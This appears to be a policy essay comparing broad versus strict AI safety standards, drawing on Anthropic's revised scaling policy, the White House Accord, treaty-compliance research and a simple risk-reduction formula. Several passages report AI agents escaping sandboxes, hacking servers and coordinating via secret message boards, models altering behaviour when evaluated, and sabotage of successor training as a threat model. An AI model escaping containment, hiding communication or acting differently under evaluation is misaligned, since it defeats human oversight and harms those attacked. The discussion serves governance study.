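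Anthropic gave further reasons when it announced the change. Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action by the whole industry. American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

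The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends to every frontier developer.

| Danger | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends to the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current protections, including filters on dangerous requests | Make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model will make a catastrophe significantly more likely |
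| Models that help expert teams to make new weapons, with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses; give policymakers proposals for detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which probably requires much stronger security |
| Models with enough access and ability to commit sabotage, for example by manipulating how their successors are trained | Publish their capabilities, its monitoring practices and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that the models will not carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
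| Models that could compress two years of AI progress into one | Pursue ambitious security research; log and analyse critical development work; assess the models' behaviour; publish the findings with outside review | Make a strong argument that state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

The last two columns differ most in the bottom row, where Anthropic promises activities, such as research and record-keeping, but recommends an outcome for the industry. Anthropic could complete every activity on its list and still be unable to show that its model is safe.

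Anthropic also made some promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their level of protection, and delay until it does. If one competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it but won't necessarily delay development. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

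A developer that had made unusually strict commitments thus decided that it could not promise to keep them alone. This supports the case for wide adoption, but less than it first seems, because Anthropic dropped the pledge before any rival had forced the decision. Williams and Freund also point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It had introduced those safeguards alone, at what it considered a reasonable burden. A company may be able to sustain restraint by itself for years while the burden is light, and need other developers to join only when it becomes heavy.

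### Rivals as an excuse

Nearly every developer can point to a less careful competitor, so a company that wants to release a risky model for profit can give the same explanation as one that would prefer to stop. A critical essay on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, predicts that pointing at competitors will become "a basically universal excuse" for going ahead whenever holding back would be costly. The essay also notes that Anthropic's old policy made an exception when another developer was crossing a threshold and Anthropic would add little to the risk. Under the new policy, Anthropic could cross first, with rivals close behind.

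After employees protested in 2018, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In early 2025 it removed that commitment, citing competition among its reasons. Wildeford allows that the change may have been justified, but he objects that companies can withdraw such promises for any reason and face very few immediate consequences.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay published the same day, that the rewrite was first and foremost about correcting design flaws. His account complicates both Anthropic's explanation and the critics'. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a very damaging pause. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

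Karnofsky also denies that developers currently face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer mutual restraint but neither dares to go first. He believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, restraint by one developer is even less useful than the race model suggests. But a broad standard that demands real restraint is also harder to get, because those companies would refuse to sign it. They would accept only rules that barely slow anyone down. Karnofsky accepts something close to this conclusion, and argues for seeking the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain".

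If a company really wants every developer to be bound, it should be visibly working to make that happen. Williams and Freund apply this test to Anthropic and find that its advocacy for regulation seems to fall short of what its own reasoning calls for, though they recognise that the political climate makes the work difficult. Anthropic's new policy adds some pressure. If the company justifies going ahead partly by the risk that other developers already pose, it must publish how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the decision. But Anthropic still judges for itself how careful its rivals are.

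Wide adoption would make it harder for a member to use competition as an excuse, because it could hardly blame a competitor that had accepted the same rule and been checked by an outsider. But one capable developer outside the standard might be enough to restore that excuse.

### Comparing companies against a common text

When each developer writes its own framework, outsiders who want to rank them have to work through different thresholds, tests and definitions. With a shared standard, all developers can answer the same questions. Felstead's paper on making safety cooperation compatible with American antitrust law lists comparability and easier auditing among the benefits of common technical standards. Karnofsky expects a similar benefit if more companies publish regular reports on the risks of their models. He admits that nothing in Anthropic's policy forces such reports to be good, but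 readers could compare companies' reports, and the weaker ones would come under pressure. The amount of pressure would depend on how worried people are about AI.

Precise standards make companies easier to compare, but they can deter some from signing. Twenty developers signed the Seoul commitments, which let each set its own thresholds and so give outsiders little help in ranking companies. A standard that required every member to run the same test and publish the score would be far more useful for comparison, but a developer that suspects it would come last has a good reason not to sign.

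Even a precisely worded standard depends on honest reporting. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. They add that it must get independent review only in narrow circumstances. If ten companies adopted the same arrangement, readers would still be relying on each company's assessment of itself.

In the race model from *Racing to the precipice*, the danger increases as teams learn more about one another. In the invented example above, a team that knew exactly how careful its rival was could work out how much safety to give up to win. So a standard that made every developer publish how close it was to some powerful capability might intensify the race it was meant to calm. Publishing how well a company guards its models seems less likely to do so.

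### Imperfect standards and their real alternatives

Mueller and Yoo argue that broad voluntary standards, which critics often dismiss as weak, should be judged against the real alternatives. An ideal system for governing AI would answer to voters, draw on the best expertise, adapt quickly and enforce its rules cheaply. They argue that no institution could do all of this, because the goals conflict. Democratic procedures take time, detailed rules go out of date, and the people who understand the technology best often have interests that differ from the public's. Rejecting standards because they fall short of this ideal is an example of what the economist Harold Demsetz called the "nirvana" fallacy. Mueller and Yoo call private standards a "second-best" solution, which they believe performs better overall than government regulation as it exists.

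They also treat adoption as evidence of quality, since companies' refusal to accept a standard can be a sign that it is bad. The developers of a private standard have to convince companies that it is useful, whereas a government can compel everyone to follow a rule that doesn't work. One of their examples is the Clipper Chip, a US government scheme for encryption hardware that would have let law enforcement read protected messages. Few adopted it, a researcher found major security flaws, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

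This reasoning works best when a standard's faults harm the people who adopt it. Anyone who relied on the Clipper Chip, for example, would have had less secure messages. With AI safety, most of the harm from a poor standard would fall on people who had no part in choosing it. Customers are also less able to judge the benefits. Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth as a way to connect devices to local networks because it offered better range and speed, which users notice, but people who pay for a chatbot wouldn't notice if a safety standard kept it from helping to cause a pandemic. Wide adoption of a safety standard may therefore show only that developers find it convenient.

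Mueller and Yoo also compare private standards with regulation, so their comparison doesn't show whether a broad private standard is better than a strict one. Their own method would treat a demanding standard with five members as a real alternative to a mild one with twenty, and would require comparing what the two achieve.

### Showing lawmakers what is workable

Mueller and Yoo defend voluntary standards largely as an alternative to regulation, while Wildeford defends them as preparation for it. He argues that good rules are hard to write in advance, especially when neither the harms nor the safeguards are well understood. He cites the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law whose reviews have sometimes taken more than four years and have delayed clean energy projects. Voluntary practice gives lawmakers evidence that a rule will work before they impose it. Airlines, for example,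 adopted safety practices through industry associations, and those practices later became the foundation for federal rules.

Wildeford notes that wide adoption can matter even before a legislature acts, because courts often look at common industry practice when deciding whether a company was negligent. Plaintiffs might then cite the industry's practice against a developer that never signed the standard. A safeguard that only two companies use would carry less weight in court.

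Some supporters of company policies make the same argument but say that voluntary action is not enough. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such policies are likely to make effective regulation easier, partly because they provide information about existing practice. Karnofsky concludes from his own conversations about policy that it is currently much easier to require what developers already do than what none of them does. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require safety frameworks, which several developers had already published voluntarily.

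But a law that copies what every developer already does may change little. Karnofsky acknowledges that regulation has not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. Showing that a safeguard is feasible also doesn't require the whole industry. Anthropic activated stronger protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, and its experience was evidence that a developer could run them and stay in business. Lawmakers could learn more about what is possible from three companies that follow a strict standard than from twenty that follow a lax one, although the twenty would probably resist less when the lax standard became law.

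Wildeford's main worry is that there may be too little time to turn voluntary practice into binding rules. Aviation had decades to do this, and AI is changing much faster. Other industries could also learn from their disasters. When the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania collapsed in 1911, it killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. An AI disaster might be so large that no one could write a law afterward. He therefore supports voluntary commitments as a starting point, but thinks governments may have to impose stronger rules earlier than they normally would, and accept a greater risk of getting them wrong.

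## The case for judging a standard by the protection it gives

People who judge a standard by the protection it gives accept that it needs signatories. But they don't count a long list of signatories as a success in itself, because companies are most willing to sign when they don't have to change anything they do. If every developer accepts a standard within a week, it may be a reasonable rule, or it may only describe what they were all already doing.

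### Why good compliance can mean easy promises

Political scientists had a similar argument about treaties in the 1990s. One group had found that states mostly kept their agreements, although hardly anyone punished breaches. They blamed the lapses on vague wording, limited capacity, and social or economic changes that governments couldn't control, and concluded that advice, money and openness worked better than sanctions. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted most of the findings but rejected the conclusion.

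They compared treaties to school orchestras. A school board member attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music. States also choose what to promise, and rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break. A high rate of compliance could therefore mean that states keep whatever promises they make, or that they only make promises that are easy to keep.

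To tell these apart, Downs and colleagues use the "depth" of an agreement, which, like stringency, is different from protectiveness. Depth is how far the agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a country was going to cut its pollution by 30 per cent anyway, a treaty that requires a 30 per cent cut has no depth, and one that requires 35 per cent has a little. Nobody can observe what a country would have done, so they suggest two rough estimates: what it was doing when it signed, or where its recent trend was heading.

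Their model explains why deep agreements need enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to reduce them. Both gain from the deal, but each would gain more by secretly keeping its own tariffs high while the other cuts. If one cheats, the other can suspend the deal for a while. Cheating is not worthwhile if the benefits lost during the suspension exceed the one-time gain.

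Deeper tariff cuts increase both the benefits of the deal and the temptation to cheat, but the temptation grows faster. In the model's main illustration, the threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of ending the deal forever can't sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. The limit exists because the countries care less about losses further in the future. At the model's discount rate, losing the deal's benefits forever is only as bad as losing 19 periods' worth of them today, so a country will cheat if it can gain more than that at once. The exact figures depend on assumptions about the two economies.

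The same logic probably applies to AI developers, but a deep AI standard would need a different penalty, such as lost contracts. If members punished a cheating developer by dropping their own safety tests, the public would suffer more than that developer.

Downs and colleagues found that many celebrated treaties required little more than countries would have done anyway. SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed a 50 to 70 per cent increase in nuclear weapons, close to what both sides had planned. Most of the reductions in ozone-destroying chemicals credited to the Montreal Protocol came before countries had ratified it. Where countries agreed to larger changes, as in world trade, enforcement generally became stronger.

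The history of oil tankers shows how much enforcement can matter. From 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged far more oil at sea than the rules allowed. Regulators then began requiring separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000. Compliance with the equipment rule was almost perfect, even though the new tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. An inspector can also check a tank in port much more easily than a discharge at sea, so better verification probably explains part of the improvement.

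One counterexample is the START treaty, which cut the nuclear warheads it covered by about 40 per cent with little provision for enforcement, though it is hard to say what would have happened if the Soviet Union had not collapsed. Downs and colleagues also acknowledge that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. A cheap new safeguard might lead AI developers to accept a rule that no penalty could have made them follow.

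### How much the White House Accord changes

The same baseline test works for an AI standard: only a change from what each signatory would have done anyway counts in its favour.

The Accord's first layer, monitoring models for dangerous capabilities, adds little protection. Business Standard noted that developers already evaluate and red-team their own models and publish safety assessments. Most of the Accord's signatories had also promised three years earlier, in 2023, to test for much the same dangers, in commitments that Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* welcomed as essential to a safe AI ecosystem. The layer may add more at xAI, which had not joined those commitments.

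The outside auditor is a larger addition, because frontier developers still do much of their own safety testing. But about two weeks before the signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory outside audits and permanent evaluators inside AI companies. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that Sam Altman had committed OpenAI to such evaluators. The Accord may require less of those two companies than they already intended to do, but the auditor could be a substantial change for Meta or xAI.

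How much the auditor adds at OpenAI also depends on the baseline. It adds almost nothing to what Altman had announced, but it may add a good deal to what OpenAI was doing in September. An announcement is a poor guide to what a company would have done, since Altman could have quietly dropped the idea.

*Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published in Homeland Security Newswire, applies to the Accord a legal test used by CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for national security risks. The committee's agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Accord, the companies write that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. The article's writer, a former CFIUS official, objects that no one could prove a company had broken such a statement, and that the companies use the firmer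 word "will" only when they promise to meet regularly. On this strict reading, the original text offers almost no protection. The December deadlines improved on it because outsiders can check whether companies meet them.

### The least willing participant

A standard that needs every developer's consent can demand no more than the least willing one will accept. Suppose three developers are negotiating how long outsiders should test each new model. The first allows no outside testing and would accept two days. The second already allows ten days and would accept 20, and the third allows 15 and would accept 30. A unanimous standard could require only two days, which would change nothing at the second and third companies. If those two wrote a standard without the first, they could require 20 days, adding ten days of testing at the second company and five at the third.

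Something like this seems to have happened with the Mediterranean Plan, an international effort to protect the sea from pollution. Downs and colleagues write that its members reached consensus by removing any meaningful restrictions on dumping and had no way to enforce the minimal targets that remained. Pollution then increased.

One remedy is to admit only states that will rarely need to break the rules and let them set and enforce stricter rules among themselves. This may help explain why treaties with many members tend to be shallow. But Downs and colleagues write that they "do not know" whether states must choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a large community.

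The argument is also weaker when a developer can refuse to join without stopping the others. Meta refused to sign the EU Code, and the Code kept its requirements. Meta's refusal could have lowered them only if the drafters had valued its signature more than the requirements it objected to. The least willing developer therefore has the most influence when the hosts badly want everyone to sign, as politicians who arrange signing ceremonies often do.

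The two-day rule in the example might also prevent more harm than the 20-day rule if the first developer is far more dangerous than the other two.

### Safeguards that need a minimum strength

Many safeguards give some protection even when they are weak. A filter that blocks half of all dangerous requests is much better than no filter. Other safeguards achieve very little until they are strong, so a mild standard for those may be almost useless.

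A "sandbox", the closed environment in which developers test a model, can be a safeguard of this kind. Suppose a developer tests 1,200 AI agents at once, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping. At least one is virtually certain to get out. If a mild standard halves each agent's chance, the probability of an escape is still above 99 per cent. A standard would have to cut each agent's chance to one in 10,000 to bring the overall probability down to about 11 per cent. If agents that find a way out can tell the others, their chances are not independent, and the sandbox gives less protection than this calculation indicates.

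These figures are invented, except for the number of agents, which comes from a real incident. In July 2026 a swarm of about 1,200 OpenAI agents was involved in an incident in which agents broke out of their sandboxes and compromised servers at Hugging Face. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports that the agents had communicated through secret message boards. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed hacking incidents involving their own models.

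On 13 October, hundreds of scientists responded with an open letter on AI and cybersecurity. dpa-AFX counted 463 signatories from 34 countries, and Infobae's *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026) reported almost 500 by 24 October. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* also lists Gillian Hadfield, one of the three researchers who described AI safety as a collective action problem in 2019. So at least one prominent advocate of cooperation among developers also wants strict containment.

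The signatories make three recommendations. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks "should immediately adopt high-assurance containment systems", starting with air gapping, which means cutting the models off from outside networks, including the internet. An international body, set up in consultation with governments and experts, should then standardise methods that "allow for greater access outside the sandbox". Finally, developers must report security incidents involving containment failures to that body, which would record them, and the incidents should eventually be made public.

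For containment, the scientists would start with the strictest rule and loosen it as better methods became available. People who put adoption first often prefer to start with a mild standard that attracts members and tighten it later. The scientists' order makes more sense for any safeguard that barely works when weakened, because a mild first version would leave the danger almost unchanged until it was tightened.

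CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that the signatories consider voluntary commitments insufficient. The letter's three recommendations don't mention voluntary commitments. One says companies "must" report incidents, which suggests a legal duty, but developers could adopt the containment rule voluntarily. The letter is therefore clearer about how strict the rules should be than about whether they should be law. It doesn't estimate how many developers would accept air gapping, which would stop them from testing a model on the live internet.

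Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to CNA, he has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to human existence. The signatories partly agree with him about the cause. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger sandboxes and procedures could have prevented. Someone who doubts that AI threatens human survival can therefore still support a minimum standard for sandboxes.

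### False assurance

A weak standard could also do harm by making a danger look controlled. Outsiders usually can't inspect a developer's safeguards, so a customer might treat the developer's signature on the standard as evidence of care. But if careless developers can sign as easily as careful ones, the customer learns very little from the signature.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent that has a 10 per cent chance each year of starting a serious security breach. The hospital's monitoring would stop half of these breaches, so its risk is 5 per cent. The agent's developer then joins a standard that lowers the chance to 9 per cent. Reassured, the hospital cancels its monitoring. Its risk rises from 5 to 9 per cent, even though the developer kept its promise and made the agent slightly safer.

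Careful developers could lose as well. If customers believe that every signatory is equally safe, they have no reason to pay more for a product whose developer does extra testing.

Some of the publicity around the Accord could plausibly have this effect. President Trump said of AI that "we're going to have it be nice and safe". The term "super intelligence" in the Accord's title might also suggest that the companies had agreed how to control machines far more capable than today's, but *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that this is Trump's preferred name for AI. Nautilus collected criticisms of the text itself. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called it "deeply unimpressive". Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, noted that nobody had defined "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or proposed a way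 to measure them.

These criticisms are good reasons not to feel reassured by the Accord, but they aren't evidence that anyone was reassured. Many informed readers mocked it. Banking regulators had started to act on AI cyber risks months earlier, and the European Central Bank had given the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. False assurance seems more likely among small customers and the general public, who have no security experts to advise them. PYMNTS also reported that some organisations targeted by AI models during testing never noticed.

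### What a modest standard can still add

Supporters of modest standards can reply that writing down current practice is useful because practice can get worse. Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons, and Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. A standard that holds developers to this year's level of testing has depth if competition would otherwise have led them to test less next year. This weakens the argument that universal acceptance shows a standard is empty.

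But the reply depends on precise wording. People could see what Anthropic had given up because its old policy described when it would pause. If a company signs only a statement that it believes it should have good controls, it can weaken them without contradicting anything it signed.

A standard that most developers already meet can also bring the others up to the same level. Gupta (2024) observes in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid* that a practice started by one technology company often spreads to the rest, as when Facebook and Instagram copied Twitter's marks for verified accounts. Google likewise joined a group, initially led by Adobe, Microsoft and others, that had developed a common way to record where digital content comes from. This also weakens the argument about the least willing participant, because a rule mild enough for that developer to accept may still require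 more than it was doing.

But the developer that has to change most also has the most to gain by cheating, so under the model of Downs and colleagues, compliance would be worst where the standard matters most. Developers can also adopt a practice in name only. Gupta gives the example of model cards, documents in which companies describe how they trained a model and what safety measures they took. Meta listed the training data in the card for its first LLaMA model but not in the card for Llama 2.

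Even a mild written standard also gives an auditor something to check. An honest public report that a company's safeguards were poor would help correct false assurance. But the Accord's audits can stay private, so customers may learn only that an audit took place and become more confident than they should be. The scientists' proposed duty to report containment failures would help more. It wouldn't force any developer to strengthen its sandbox, but it could alert organisations that hadn't noticed an attack.

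None of these replies helps much with safeguards that need a minimum strength. A weak sandbox doesn't become safer when its owner describes it accurately and an auditor confirms the description. Audits of the models themselves may also miss dangers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve this. An auditor could confirm that a developer had run every promised test and still not know how its model behaves in ordinary use.

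## The case for judging a standard by total risk reduced

People who judge a standard by the total risk it removes consider the number of signatories and the strength of the rules together. They have no general preference for broad standards or strict ones, because either could reduce more risk in a particular case. Karnofsky's aim of getting the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain" is close to this, although he also counts the burden on companies.

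### Adding up the risk

The calculation needs three numbers for each member:

- s, its share of the total risk before the standard
- r, the fraction of that risk the rule would remove if the member carried it out fully, compared with what it would have done anyway
- c, how far the member actually carries the rule out, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely)

Multiply the three numbers for each member and add up the results. Then subtract the extra risk from leakage to outsiders (K). In symbols, with Σ meaning a sum over all members:

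Total risk removed = Σ (s × r × c) − K

Because the calculation multiplies s, r and c, a signatory adds nothing if any of them is zero. This applies both to a signatory that ignores the rule and to one that was already doing everything the rule requires.

Suppose five developers, A to E, carry 100 points of risk between them. The points could stand for expected deaths or any other measure of harm. Standard L is lenient and cuts a member's risk by 10 per cent, and all five developers accept it. Standard H is strict and cuts a member's risk by 50 per cent, but only A and B accept it. For now, assume that members comply fully and that no risk shifts to non-members.

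| Developer | Risk before | Saved by L | Saved by H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 3 | 15 |
| B | 25 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| C | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 15 | 1.5 | 0 |
| E | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 27.5 |

H removes nearly three times as much risk as L with fewer than half the members. It would still remove more than L if its only members were D and E, the two developers with the least risk, because it would remove half of their combined 25 points, or 12.5. If only E accepted H, it would remove just 5 points, less than L.

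An agreement with many members can also cover only a small share of the problem. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, needed a minimum level of participation to take effect. In *Towards a Better Climate Treaty* (2002), the economist Scott Barrett objected that this minimum was so low that the treaty could take effect while limiting less than a third of global emissions.

H stays ahead of L even with fairly large changes to the other numbers. If A and B carried out only 40 per cent of what H requires, H would still save 11 points, slightly more than L with perfect compliance. If A had already planned to adopt all the safeguards in both standards, A would add nothing to either total, and H would still save 12.5 points to L's 7.

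### When risk moves to outsiders

A familiar problem in climate policy is leakage, in which some countries cut their emissions, industries that burn a lot of fuel gain an advantage in the others, and emissions there rise. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, writes that concern about leakage was part of the reason the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, warn of a similar "regulatory flight" in AI, in which developers move their activities to places with less burdensome rules.

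In the example, L has no leakage because all five developers are members. Before leakage, H reduces total risk by 17.5 points more than L, so H is better unless its leakage exceeds 17.5 points. For that to happen, the combined risk from C, D and E would have to grow by almost 40 per cent from its starting level of 45 points.

How likely that is depends on how careless the outsiders are. Suppose risk is proportional to the number of customers, and that C, D and E are exactly as risky per customer as A and B were before H. A customer who leaves A for C then loses the protection of H, but even if half of A's and B's customers left, H would still save 13.75 points. If the outsiders are twice as risky per customer, H reduces risk by less than L once about 21 per cent of those customers have moved. If more than a third move, total risk is higher than it would have been with no standard at all.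 Leakage therefore does the most harm when the developers who reject a strict standard are the least careful ones, and they are probably the most likely to reject it.

Risk can also move down the supply chain, to companies that build products on other companies' models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) cautions that imposing safety duties only on the makers of general-purpose models could give a "free pass" to specialist firms that profit from very risky uses. Even if A and B followed H perfectly, a start-up could adapt their models for such a use and cancel part of the gain. An estimate of leakage based only on what C, D and E do would not include this.

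Fear of leakage can weaken the rules themselves. After the United States announced that it would not ratify Kyoto, Canada and Japan worried about losing business to it. According to Barrett, they insisted on generous credit for their carbon sinks, such as forests, before they would ratify. The United States' decision reduced both the treaty's coverage and what it required of the countries that stayed.

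Leakage can also give members a reason to act against outsiders. The Montreal Protocol bans trade in ozone-depleting substances between members and non-members. Trade bans usually hurt the countries that impose them, so a threat to impose one may not be credible. The protocol's threat was enough to persuade countries to join, and Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that it was credible mainly because members worried that production would otherwise shift to non-members.

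### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The formula assumes that each developer's risk adds to everyone else's. Economists traditionally made the same assumption about public goods, benefits that people share whether or not they helped to pay for them. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, the largest contribution determines it, as when several people try for a prize that matters enormously to the whole community and one success is enough.

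Hirshleifer found that, compared with the ordinary case where contributions add up, people undersupply weakest-link goods less and best-shot goods more. Someone responsible for one link can't leave the work to others, because nothing the others do will make up for a broken link. But when one success is enough, everyone is tempted to wait for somebody else to achieve it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory in the laboratory, and the results strongly confirmed it.

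This is only mildly reassuring about AI. People do their share in a weakest-link situation if they care about the result and know that it depends on them. A developer that doubts the danger has no such motive, and under the weakest-link rule its neglect can undo everyone else's work.

The type of harm can reverse the comparison between L and H. Suppose thieves want to steal any one of the five developers' models, and all five are equally well protected at first. L makes theft 10 per cent less likely to succeed at every developer, so the danger falls from 100 points to 90. Under H, the thieves ignore A and B and steal from C, so the danger stays at 100.

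Now suppose that harms add up again, but the safeguard, like a sandbox for AI agents, gives no protection until it reaches a certain strength. L saves nothing if it requires only a weaker version. H still saves 27.5 points if its version is strong enough.

If both conditions hold, neither standard does any good. Attackers get around H by going to C, and L's safeguards are too weak to stop them anywhere. Only a strong rule that all five developers accept would help. The people who put adoption first and the people who put protection first would each be right about what is wrong with the other side's standard.

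A weak safeguard may still be worth having as one layer among several. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) suggests using multiple independent defences, so that if one fails, others still work. If a filter, an account check and later monitoring each stop half of the attempts that reach them, one attempt in eight succeeds. The benefit is smaller if the same trick defeats all three.

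The best-shot rule applies mainly to safety research. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of advances in formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified. Once one developer publishes a reliable method, the others can copy it. A standard that led only A to do such research could therefore prevent more harm than either L or H.

Some of that research might be done without a standard. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, used a classification from Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* to compare the technical problems of AI safety to defending the Earth against asteroids. One country may gain enough from solving such a problem to pay for the solution alone. AI Impacts expected governments in charge of AI development to make a substantial attempt, provided they were not racing one another. A country can do some research for its own benefit and still do much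 less than would be best for the world, so this expectation is compatible with Hirshleifer's finding about best-shot goods. A company receives a smaller share of the benefit than a country does, so its shortfall is likely to be larger.

### Which form fits which danger

For some kinds of misuse, the total harm is roughly the sum of the harm done with each public model. A petty fraudster will probably use whichever chatbot is at hand, so better safeguards at A prevent some fraud even if C has none. Someone determined to make a biological weapon is more likely to try several models and needs help from only one capable model, so the danger depends on the least protected one. A standard like H could therefore be good at reducing fraud but nearly useless against the most determined attackers.

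Model theft is closer to a pure weakest-link problem. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015), a paper on incentives for computer security, includes a model in which an attacker takes over the least protected part of a connected system. Everyone's risk is e^(−m), where e is about 2.718 and m is the lowest level of protection anyone has chosen. If four developers have protection of 3 and the fifth has 1, the risk is 0.37. Raising the first four to 5 leaves the risk unchanged, while raising the fifth to 2 cuts it to 0.14. When protection costs everyone the same, equal protection is best, which supports a common minimum.

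But thieves also care about what they are stealing. If only A and B have models that could do serious damage, poor security at C hardly matters and H protects the right targets. The weakest link is the least protected developer whose model is worth stealing, and C could become that developer within months if it catches up.

Every developer adds to the danger of losing control over a model, not just the least careful one, even though this looks like another weakest-link problem. AI Safety Fundamentals, an educational programme, points out that a few harmful decisions, perhaps even one by a well-meaning developer, may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each point in the example is a tenth of a percentage point, so that A has a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, B 2.5 per cent and so on down to 1 per cent for E. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe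 is 9.6 per cent. L lowers it to 8.7 per cent and H to 7.0 per cent. H is still much better, even though any of the five could cause the catastrophe alone, because the combined chance is close to the sum of the separate chances when they are small and independent.

The weakest-link form applies when one outsider is very likely to cause a disaster. If C's chance of causing one were 90 per cent, H would lower the overall chance only from 90.8 to 90.5 per cent, while L would lower it to 82.3 per cent. So the case for bringing in every developer depends on how reckless the worst one is, not just on whether it could cause a catastrophe by itself.

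Racing between developers doesn't fit neatly into any of Hirshleifer's three forms. AI Impacts takes another category from Barrett, "mutual restraint", for dangers that are avoided when everyone refrains from something, such as spreading nuclear weapons. It applies this category to governments that might rush to build superintelligent AI and keep the benefits for themselves. A standard against racing would need to include every serious competitor, but developers far behind the frontier could probably stay out without much effect.

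### Broad, shallow treaties and narrow, deep ones

Barrett argues that an effective climate treaty must attract broad participation, get its members to comply and require them to cut emissions substantially. These requirements correspond closely to s, c and r in the formula. The United Nations climate convention, which came before Kyoto, met only the first two. By 2008 every country except Andorra, the Holy See, Iraq and Somalia had joined, and compliance was perfect. But the convention did not require its members to reduce emissions, so its direct effect under the formula was zero.

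Kyoto did require cuts, averaging about 5 per cent, but only from industrialised countries and only for five years. The United States didn't take part, and Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30 per cent above its target. Barrett calculates that global emissions would have kept rising even with full participation and perfect compliance. He also thinks that fixing one of the three weaknesses usually makes another worse. If negotiators add penalties, for example, countries may ask for easier targets to avoid them.

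*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* gives some reason to be less pessimistic. It analysed more than 200 global environmental treaties and found that more specific obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement did not, and provisions to assist members increased participation. If AI developers behaved like states in this respect, a standard could raise c through better monitoring and enforcement without losing members. That is a big assumption, since a government can join a treaty for diplomatic reasons that a company doesn't have.

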